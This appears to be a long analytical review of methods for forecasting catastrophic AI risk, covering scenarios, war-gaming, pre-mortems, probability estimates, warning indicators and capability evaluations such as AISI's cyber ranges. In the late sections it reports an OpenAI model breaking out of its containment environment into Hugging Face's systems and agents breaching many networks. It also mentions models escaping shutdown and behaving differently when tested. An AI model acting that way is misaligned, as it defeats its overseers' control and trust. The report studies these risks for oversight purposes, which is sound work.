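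This is good evidence that a story like *AI 2027* can mislead its readers, including experts, but it does not show that AI catastrophe is unlikely. A catastrophe is at least as likely as any one story that ends in it, because its probability includes every route to it. A reader who finds a mistake in one step of a story has a reason to doubt that route, and should then ask whether another route would also end in catastrophe.

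Writers can reduce the problem. In Tversky and Kahneman's questions about a health survey, 65% of respondents committed the fallacy when asked for percentages of men, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. A scenario team could ask its readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say in how many of them AI automates most AI research, then in how many of those the developers lose control. It should ask before anyone reads the story. Leaving out probabilities, as CFG did, avoids false precision, but readers may still base their own estimates on whichever future they found most memorable.

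### Role-play

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Shahar Avin, a researcher on global risks, compares ways of imagining the future of AI. He finds plenty of imagination in films and novels, but also commercial pressure to entertain, a habit of giving AI a robot body, and few consequences for authors who mislead. Specialists reason more carefully, but their predictions have a poor record, and their disagreements can leave an audience unsure what to do. Avin also warns that people focus on utopia and doom and neglect the many possibilities in between.

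Avin argued that realistic role-play deserved more attention, and that argument led directly to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. They decide what to build, whom to trust and how much to spend on safety. Facilitators then work out the consequences, which everyone faces in the next round.

A written scenario contains only the reactions its authors thought of, whereas in a game the person playing a rival government can do something nobody planned. If one team slows its research to test a dangerous model and announces this as a sign of good faith, the other team may see a chance to get ahead. Officials who have watched this happen are more likely to ask how other countries would see a real pause.

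*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games. It describes races as destabilising and reports that players repeatedly reached international agreements that then came under strain. These results show how people reason under the rules of the game, which may not be how governments would act. Designers who make safety research slow and reward the first team to build a powerful system should expect players to race. Players also face much lower stakes than real ministers, who might lose a war or an election.

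Avin notes that the quality of role-play depends heavily on who attends and how good the facilitators are. If nobody present understands how companies test models, the players may spend an hour negotiating an inspection that could not work. Role-play is probably better for finding weaknesses in a plan than for estimating how often the plan would fail.

### The Belfer Center pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the pre-mortem for business projects. The organiser asks a team to assume that its project has failed, and each member writes down why. This lets colleagues who would hesitate to criticise the plan do so without seeming disloyal. In a pre-mortem on AI, the team assumes that the disaster has happened and works backwards to the decisions that allowed it.

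*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and colleagues present two hypothetical cases and nine predictions about how the first such attack will happen.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The team chose these thresholds because some frontier AI laws use similar ones. The thresholds in the MIT expert study are far higher, at a million deaths or $100 billion, so the pre-mortem and the study's percentages describe very different events.

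In their main finding, Casper and his colleagues expect the first major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed model. Closed models run only on computers that the developer controls or authorises, so the developer can check requests, block answers and suspend users. Once an open-weight model is public, the developer loses most of these options.

Casper's advice to developers of closed models begins with accepting that they cannot make a model as useful as possible and as safe as possible. A model that can help with legitimate virus research can probably help someone create a dangerous pathogen. He recommends that developers:

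- remove hazardous biological research from the training data;
- train models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones;
- monitor requests, answers and longer sequences of actions;
- watch for users whose questions form a worrying pattern.

He considers these measures strong, though not perfect, when a developer uses all of them well. He is much less hopeful about open-weight models, for which developers have fewer reliable safeguards. He describes the aim for governments as making serious incidents rarer and easier to endure.

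Casper told the Gazette that a major event will happen eventually, and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, if not already. A pre-mortem cannot support either claim, because it starts by assuming that the disaster has happened. Casper bases them instead on his view that models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are already far better than people at persistent hacking, and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six months. He therefore expects an open-weight model with similar hacking ability by around Christmas 2026, a forecast anyone will be able to check. He is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, where there is less public research and no major incident to study.

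The nine predictions about how the first attack will happen can be tested only if an attack occurs, so they will remain untested if governments follow the advice and nothing happens. The team also hopes its work will improve the discussion after a first attack, so that governments can prevent a second.

### Putting forecasts into scenarios

Scenario writers often omit probabilities, and forecasters often don't say what anyone should do about their forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) try to connect the two methods. They advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, and not to build a plan around one predicted date.

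Forecasts of when AI will surpass people depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. A government that planned around either date would be relying partly on the wording of the question.

In the example above, a planner could use forecasts to choose the two speeds. Some leaders of AI companies expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, so the fast scenarios should include its arrival that early, while the slow ones could put it decades away. The planner doesn't have to decide who is right before asking whether hospitals could cope at either speed.

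Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning. A defence ministry prepares for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the war is plausible, would have serious consequences and would take a lot of preparation. They urge planners to include inconvenient futures and to name in advance the developments that would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help.

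They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether she could change that chance. It would help her more to know that the chance is 20% under present policy and 12% if companies had to protect their models better. Forecasters would need a causal argument for the difference, and scenario writers can help by spelling out how the policy would change events.

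The RAND team used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus for the primary drafting of its study, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts, and reviewed and revised the text. The study recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but three such organisations built the models used to draft it. This doesn't show that the advice is biased. Human review should catch false statements, but it may be worse at catching a possibility that all three models left out.

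The comparison with defence also has a limit. Defence ministries have large budgets and full-time contingency planners, so they can prepare for many wars at once. A small AI office may be able to afford only two or three plans. To choose which futures to plan for, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely they are.

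## Probability forecasts and the choice of warning indicators

Several groups publish probabilities for an AI catastrophe, and a small office could start from those. The figures range from a fraction of 1% to 20% or more, partly because forecasters have answered questions about different events and partly because they disagree. Nobody can check the estimates against past AI catastrophes, so researchers have also started looking for nearer-term events that would give good reason to change them.

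### Current estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has collected estimates from several groups of forecasters. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier forecasting questions). It also repeatedly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and between 19 May and 10 June 2026 the panel answered questions about catastrophe. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of forecasts by AI models.

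The tournament figure below comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). All are medians.

| Source | Who answered | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Experts | AI causes the human population to fall below 5,000 | – | – | 3% |
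| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AIRO, 10 September 2026 | Four AI models | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The tournament figure is for near-total extinction, while the other two rows cover events with roughly 800 million deaths or more, so the table doesn't show that the risk has risen since 2022. The panel and AIRO definitions are close enough to compare, and for 2050 the AIRO figure is three times the panel's. The models answered three months later, after several alarming incidents over the summer, but they might also have produced different figures from the same evidence. The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues gave much higher numbers, partly because it used a lower threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion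 in losses.

Differences in definition don't explain all the disagreement between forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. If everyone died by 2036, the panel's event, a tenth of humanity dying by 2050, would also have happened. Hubinger must therefore give the panel's event a probability above 10%, at least five times the median expert's.

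The panel's 2% also depends heavily on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts considered one future in which AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant and another in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. For 2030, the medians were 0.08% and 1%, a proportionally wider gap. An official choosing between these numbers should probably start by checking which future looks more like the present.

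### How AIRO works

AIRO uses large language models to make its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute selects the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability, with only one from each model family. The dashboard started with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Each model gives a probability for each event over periods from six months to the end of the century, and the dashboard displays the median.

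The median of four forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 6%. The lowest was 1.5%, from Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, so those two add up to 12%, and neither can be below 4.5% because neither is above 7.5%. Three of the forecasts were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's was far below them. The mean of all four is 5.25%.

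The four models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two companies made them and they probably learned from much of the same text, including a great deal of argument about AI catastrophe. They are also forecasting the behaviour of systems like themselves. If models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as Anthropic fears, it seems unwise to rely on them alone for this question.

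The institute also asks how the forecasts depend on AI progress. The models' median prediction for the top score on the Epoch index on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model's forecast of catastrophe by 2030 rose when it was based on a higher score, set so that the model's predicted chance of exceeding it was only 25%. The forecasts rose by a combined factor of 1.42, which would take the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

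AIRO's main advantage is that its models can answer hundreds of questions about different harms, periods and thresholds, and repeat the whole set whenever the news changes. Some of these questions are about smaller harms, such as epidemics and cyber incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. By October, Harford was reporting the 2050 catastrophe probability as less than 5%, so it may already have fallen. But frequent changes in a forecast don't necessarily track changes in the risk, and for this event nobody will be able to check whether they do for a long time.

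### Why skill on short questions may not carry over

The best argument for taking the models seriously is their record. In July 2026, one of them matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. But the events on such a test have to resolve soon enough to be scored. A forecaster can become good at predicting them by learning how often governments fall or share prices drop, and there is no similar history for AI catastrophes.

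Very small probabilities are also hard to score, even for ordinary events. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.5% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose real chance is 2%. There is a 13% chance that none of the events happens and a 27% chance that exactly one does, so about two times in five his record would look good even though his estimates were too low by a factor of four. This kind of record can easily fail to show the difference between the panel's 0.3% for 2030 and a figure four times as large.

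*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based partly on conversations with people at the institute, reports that an earlier test found models significantly worse at conditional forecasts (those with an "if" in them) than at ordinary ones. The experts expected steady improvement but thought the models still trailed the best superforecasters. AIRO's figure of 1.42 is a conditional forecast. Even if it is accurate, better models may not cause the extra risk, because a race between companies could produce both higher scores and more dangerous shortcuts.

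*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that reappeared in October 2026, argues that people treat these numbers like the output of a tested model, though the numbers are closer to guesses, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a better explanation. The essay objects to forecasts of existential risk from AI, not to forecasting in general. One of its writers advises the institute's expert panel and thinks highly of it.

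The essay is right that nobody has validated the numbers, but that does not make the risk small. No validated method supports a confident guess of zero either. Harford reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

### What a record without events can tell

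The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is a constant p. The chance of ten years without one is then (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly rates above about 26%. Even at a rate of 20% a year, a decade would pass without a catastrophe about one time in nine.

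The estimates in the table are far lower than that. AIRO's 6% by 2050 is about 0.25% a year, and the panel's 2% is about 0.08%. Ruling out the AIRO rate by the same standard would take roughly 1,200 quiet years, and ruling out the panel's would take roughly 3,600.

A quiet decade would also do little to decide between the AIRO rate and the panel's rate. Its probability is 97.5% at the AIRO rate and 99.2% at the panel's. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would end such a decade at 49.6% for the AIRO rate and 50.4% for the panel's.

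The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. AIRO's forecast for the 12 months after launch was only 0.01%. The later figures imply an average of about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030, 0.29% a year between 2030 and 2050, and 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. These averages are rough because the medians come from separate questions. If the danger depends on abilities that AI systems do not yet have, the years before they gain them are weak evidence of the risk afterwards. The record is also harder to use for extinction, because anyone able to look at it lives in a world where extinction has not happened.

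Pandemics, unlike AI catastrophes, have a historical record from which forecasters can estimate a base rate. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) could start from four pandemics in a hundred years. At 4% a year, the chance of at least one in a decade is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 33.5%. People can dispute whether the next decade will resemble the past ten, but the record gives them a starting estimate.

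Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from AI by observing smaller ones. Some smaller losses will probably occur. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and members of the public said 35%. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from a cyberattack or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

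However, going from 50 deaths to 800 million is a long extrapolation. If disasters become half as common with each tenfold rise in the minimum death toll, about one in 150 disasters with at least 50 deaths would kill at least 800 million people. If they become a fifth as common instead, about one in 110,000 would. A researcher could not tell which pattern is right from a handful of small disasters, and an AI takeover might not follow the same pattern as those disasters.

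### How much an indicator is worth

Forecasters need indicators because they can't determine the rate from the record. A good indicator is an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would noticeably change people's estimates.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3%. She is considering an indicator, such as an independent laboratory finding that an AI model can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. She gives this finding a 20% chance and says it would raise her estimate to 9%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 1.5% if the finding does not occur, because the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each case, have to average 3% (0.20 × 9% + 0.80 × 1.5% = 3%).

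The forecaster has a one-in-five chance of raising her estimate by 6 points and a four-in-five chance of lowering it by 1.5, so on average it will move by 2.4 points in either direction. Good news, which would lower her estimate, is therefore part of the indicator's value.

McCaslin and colleagues measure an indicator's "value of information" with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to measure how far a new set of probabilities is from an old one. Call the catastrophe U and the indicator C. In its usual form, the calculation is:

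VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the probability of the catastrophe if the indicator occurs, and D compares a new probability q with an old probability p:

D(q, p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

In the example, D is 0.0588 for the move from 3% to 9% and 0.0068 for the move from 3% to 1.5%. Weighting these by 0.20 and 0.80 and adding the results gives a value of 0.0172 bits. A bit is the information in the result of one fair coin toss.

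That number is easier to interpret as a share of the most this forecaster could learn. Finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give the forecaster 0.194 bits of information on average, and the indicator gives 8.9% of that. The table compares the indicator with two others.

| Indicator | Chance it occurs | Estimate if it does | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of the oracle's value |
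|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 20% | 9% | 1.5% | 8.9% |
| An AI system seizes a nuclear arsenal | 0.01% | 90% | 2.99% | 0.2% |
| A model gets top marks on a popular test | 90% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The seizure of a nuclear arsenal would be far more alarming than anything a laboratory might find. But the forecaster is almost sure it won't happen, and she will learn almost nothing when it doesn't. This makes it about a fortieth as useful as the first indicator. The test result is also a poor indicator, because it will probably happen but would hardly change her mind.

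Value of information concerns beliefs, not decisions, so it leaves out the cost of monitoring an indicator, how early the warning comes and whether anyone could act on it. An agency might sensibly monitor for a very unlikely event if monitoring costs little and the right response is obvious.

### The conditional-trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried to find better indicators by interviewing people about what would change their minds. They called the method "conditional trees". A tree starts from a person's current estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. It branches at each indicator into a future where the indicator event happens and one where it does not, and each branch ends with a new estimate.

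The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to estimate the chance of extinction, then to name events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. Most interviews produced a sequence of increasingly strong signs, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each participant could win $1,000 if their interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

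The interviewers and several colleagues then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. Under the heading "administrative disempowerment", for example, the question was whether by 2030 AI systems in some country would do any of several things to a large part of the population, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of people for more than a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

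An official who tracks only how a precisely worded forecast question resolves can miss events very close to what the question was about. The median expert on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this did not count, because the models had already been released.

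Eight superforecasters then rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. These ratings and some other selection rules reduced the list to 13 questions, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of those. In a later survey they rated two more questions from the interviews, along with popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The researchers had chosen the popular questions mainly by how many people had answered them.

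| Question | Where it came from | Share of the oracle's value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI (2050) | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible (2030) | Interviews | 1.37% |
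| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Websites | 0.28% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test | Websites | 0.27% |

Among questions that will settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). For 2050 to 2070 they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few answers that this could be chance. Harms made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 7% on the websites, where almost half the questions were about how quickly AI would advance.

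This is good evidence that popular questions make poor indicators of extinction risk. But the comparison may not have been a fair test of the method, because website users pick questions that interest them, while the people in the study could gain $1,000 by being informative. A cheaper approach, such as simply asking a few researchers to write informative questions, might have done nearly as well.

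The ranking of the questions is unreliable. With only eight forecasters, one person with strong views could put a question at the top, and McCaslin and colleagues say that this raised the ranking of the question on administrative disempowerment. For each question, at least one respondent learned little or nothing from it. The quick first round was also an unreliable filter. The researchers kept a question about AI making purchases on its own, which they had picked at random from the bottom half of the list. When 11 experts worried about AI risk later rated some of the questions, it came second among those for 2030.

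The two groups also started so far apart that the superforecasters would be less worried about extinction after administrative disempowerment than the experts were before it. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction by 2100 was 0.25%, and they said the event would multiply their estimates by about 13. That would raise 0.25% to just over 3%. The experts started at 16.8% and would have roughly doubled their estimate, to about 32%.

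The more serious problem for a warning system is that the most informative question in the table is whether AI will already have caused deaths on a large scale while the response failed. Such an event would certainly change minds, but too late to prevent those deaths. The questions about disempowerment and power-seeking scored lower, but they leave more time to act, which is a reason to prefer them.

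### Artificial canaries

Forecasters can also look for earlier indicators among the technical advances that would make a dangerous system possible. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way of doing this.

The method starts from a future event, and experts identify the milestones on the way to it. Cremer and Whittlestone recommend asking engineers what their current methods cannot do, and psychologists which human abilities machines lack, rather than asking engineers directly what human-level AI would require. Engineers and psychologists can answer the recommended questions from their daily work, and each limitation they name becomes a milestone.

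Next, the experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows progress on B. They might agree that a system must handle abstract concepts before it can reason about things it cannot observe, and that it needs both abilities before it can reason well about causes. Drawing the arrows makes the experts state assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated.

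Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that everything beyond them depends on. Reaching a milestone that unlocks ten others is a sign that several advances may soon arrive together.

As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what stood between current methods and AI that could match an average adult on the mental abilities that matter for work. They drew the graph themselves and found three candidates:

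- Variable binding and disentangled representation, which means separating the parts of what a system perceives and handling them as symbols that can stand for different things. They thought grammar, mathematical reasoning and concept formation depended on it.
- Flexible memory, which means storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and reusing it. They expected this to let systems learn continually and revise old conclusions.
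- Positing unobservables, which means using ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or another person's intentions.

No systematic effort to track these three since 2021 is widely known. Cremer and Whittlestone called their method a prototype and left the testing to others. Tracking would be difficult because the descriptions include no agreed test and no score that would trigger a warning.

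Today's language models write grammatical prose and solve hard mathematical problems, both of which the graph placed after the first canary. The models may have acquired something like variable binding along the way without anyone raising an alarm, or they may have reached these abilities by another route, in which case the graph's arrows were wrong. Finding out would take research into the models' inner workings, and a warning sign that is so hard to detect is of little use to a regulator.

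Cremer and Whittlestone warn that an inaccurate graph could direct attention to the wrong research, and that an accurate one could help developers by showing them what to work on. They still favor a low bar for calling a milestone a canary, since watching a few harmless milestones does less harm than missing an important one. The method also depends on some delay between the canary and the advances that follow it. If one breakthrough brings the rest within weeks, the canary will be accurate but too late to act on.

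The method may work better for narrower harms. The paper's other example is the use of social-media bots to manipulate voters. People who run online campaigns could say what limits them, perhaps that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Researchers could then watch for improvements in bots' conversational ability and warn election officials before the bots became convincing.

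### What would change sceptics' and worried experts' minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were worried about it (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the worried participants were specialists. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would bring their views closer together. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

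Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of its probability by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

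The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, but said they would worry more if AI systems were caught seeking power or if lethal new technologies appeared. The worried group cared more about whether researchers could prevent misalignment. Neither side expected to learn much about the risk from AI's economic effects over the next few years or from progress in many of its abilities.

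Both the sceptics and the worried group would shift their views depending on whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar body found by 2030 that a model had dangerous abilities such as replicating on its own and avoiding shutdown. If so, the sceptics would worry more; if not, the worried group would worry a little less, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from the two groups, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

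Much of the disagreement is about what happens after 2030. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were quite close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group had in mind the large animals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents.

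Participants also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers have studied something new. But if everyone is watching everyone else, a whole group can hold its view for longer than the evidence justifies, or change it on very little evidence.

Some real intrusions into computer systems since then look like what the sceptics asked for. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of the environment meant to contain it and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Harvard Gazette reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of company and government systems in the United States and Australia during the year.

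They do not clearly settle any of the formal questions. The METR question was about replication and avoiding shutdown, and breaking into a computer is neither. The power-seeking question from the conditional-trees study comes closer, because its list of behaviours includes hacking. But the behaviour must also lead developers to try to disable or destroy a system worth more than $5 million, and OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models is a milder step.

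The expert panel's survey closed more than a month before news of the Hugging Face breach, so its 2% forecast for 2050 can't reflect that breach. To investigate whether the breaches changed any sceptic's mind, the institute could ask the same people the same question again and compare the answers.

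## Capability tests and incident records as alarms

Several of the indicators that forecasters found informative, such as a model copying itself and avoiding shutdown, depend on capability tests, which check what AI models can do. These tests can give an earlier warning than incident records, which cover what has already gone wrong, but only of dangers that someone thought to test for.

### From a threat to an alarm level

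*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes how capability tests could warn of extreme harm, meaning something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Very few tests at the time were designed to warn of harm on that scale.

An evaluator starts with a threat, such as criminals using an AI model to shut down a hospital network. She identifies the abilities the attack needs: finding flaws in software, writing programs that exploit them, moving between computers and avoiding detection. For each ability she builds tasks with a clear pass or fail, some easy and some very hard, so she can watch scores rise over successive models. Finally, she picks the score that will trigger the alarm.

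Shevlane and colleagues listed nine abilities worth testing, including cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and self-proliferation (escaping to other computers and earning money to run there). They would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities were sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A high score therefore isn't evidence that anyone will misuse the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes this in terms from safety engineering. For biological weapons, the model's ability is the hazard, the release of a pathogen is the event, and mass injury and death are the consequence. Testing for the hazard gives a long lead time, but a great deal would still have to happen before a model that could help make a weapon led to an attack.

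The alarm should be set below the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete 80% of the steps in a simulated attack. Its developer needs three months to build safeguards, and scores have been rising by about 10 points in that time. The test may also understate the model's ability by 10 points, because users often find better ways to prompt a model than its testers did. (GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step.) The alarm should then sound at 60%.

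Developers can get more notice by testing weaker models before they train a stronger one, and by repeating the tests during training. This works only if the ability being tested grows gradually. Shevlane and colleagues warned that some abilities appear only in larger models, so tests on weaker models would miss them.

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, illustrates the whole sequence from threat to measurement to conclusion. METR started from the threats that AI could automate AI research and that a model could replicate outside its developer's control. It then measured the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR had already judged that models slightly better than GPT-5 were unlikely to pose either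 danger, and it concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was such a model.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, has been building harder and harder hacking tests since 2023. The simpler ones are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

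Each puzzle tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over a company's whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

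| Range | Tested | Defences | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Weak, nobody defending | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Same | Newer version of Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial systems) | May 2026 | Weak, nobody defending | Newer version of Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | Hardened, with automated protection but nobody defending | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra every completed run, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

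The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the December ones from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

With only ten runs, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. It probably wasn't only luck, because the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which the older one had failed to finish. Small samples matter most when a model fails every time. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has a 35% chance of failing ten in a row, so an evaluator could easily conclude that it lacks the ability. But an attacker who can try 22 times without being caught has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once with the same model.

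AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The models started with a computer on the network but no passwords, and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. Headlines said GPT-6.2 Astra did this in about five hours, but that was its fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

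The network was easier to attack than a well-run company's. No security team was monitoring it, and AISI had switched off one of Windows's main protections for stored passwords because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so members of the public could not simply have repeated the attack. An official at the National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

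The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for the models' hacking skill, since a bigger budget or a human partner could improve it. But the results don't establish a minimum success rate against real companies, which may have people ready to disconnect an intruder.

Zero Energy gave almost no warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and the next model tested always did. The Last Ones gave more warning because AISI also counted the steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps without ever finishing, so anyone following the averages could see that models were already halfway through.

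### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

AI companies run similar tests and compare the results with danger levels they defined in advance. OpenAI's levels are part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous abilities. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the next level, Critical, for its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September, it placed Astra at that level in *Path to Astra* (2026).

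A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August. These flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

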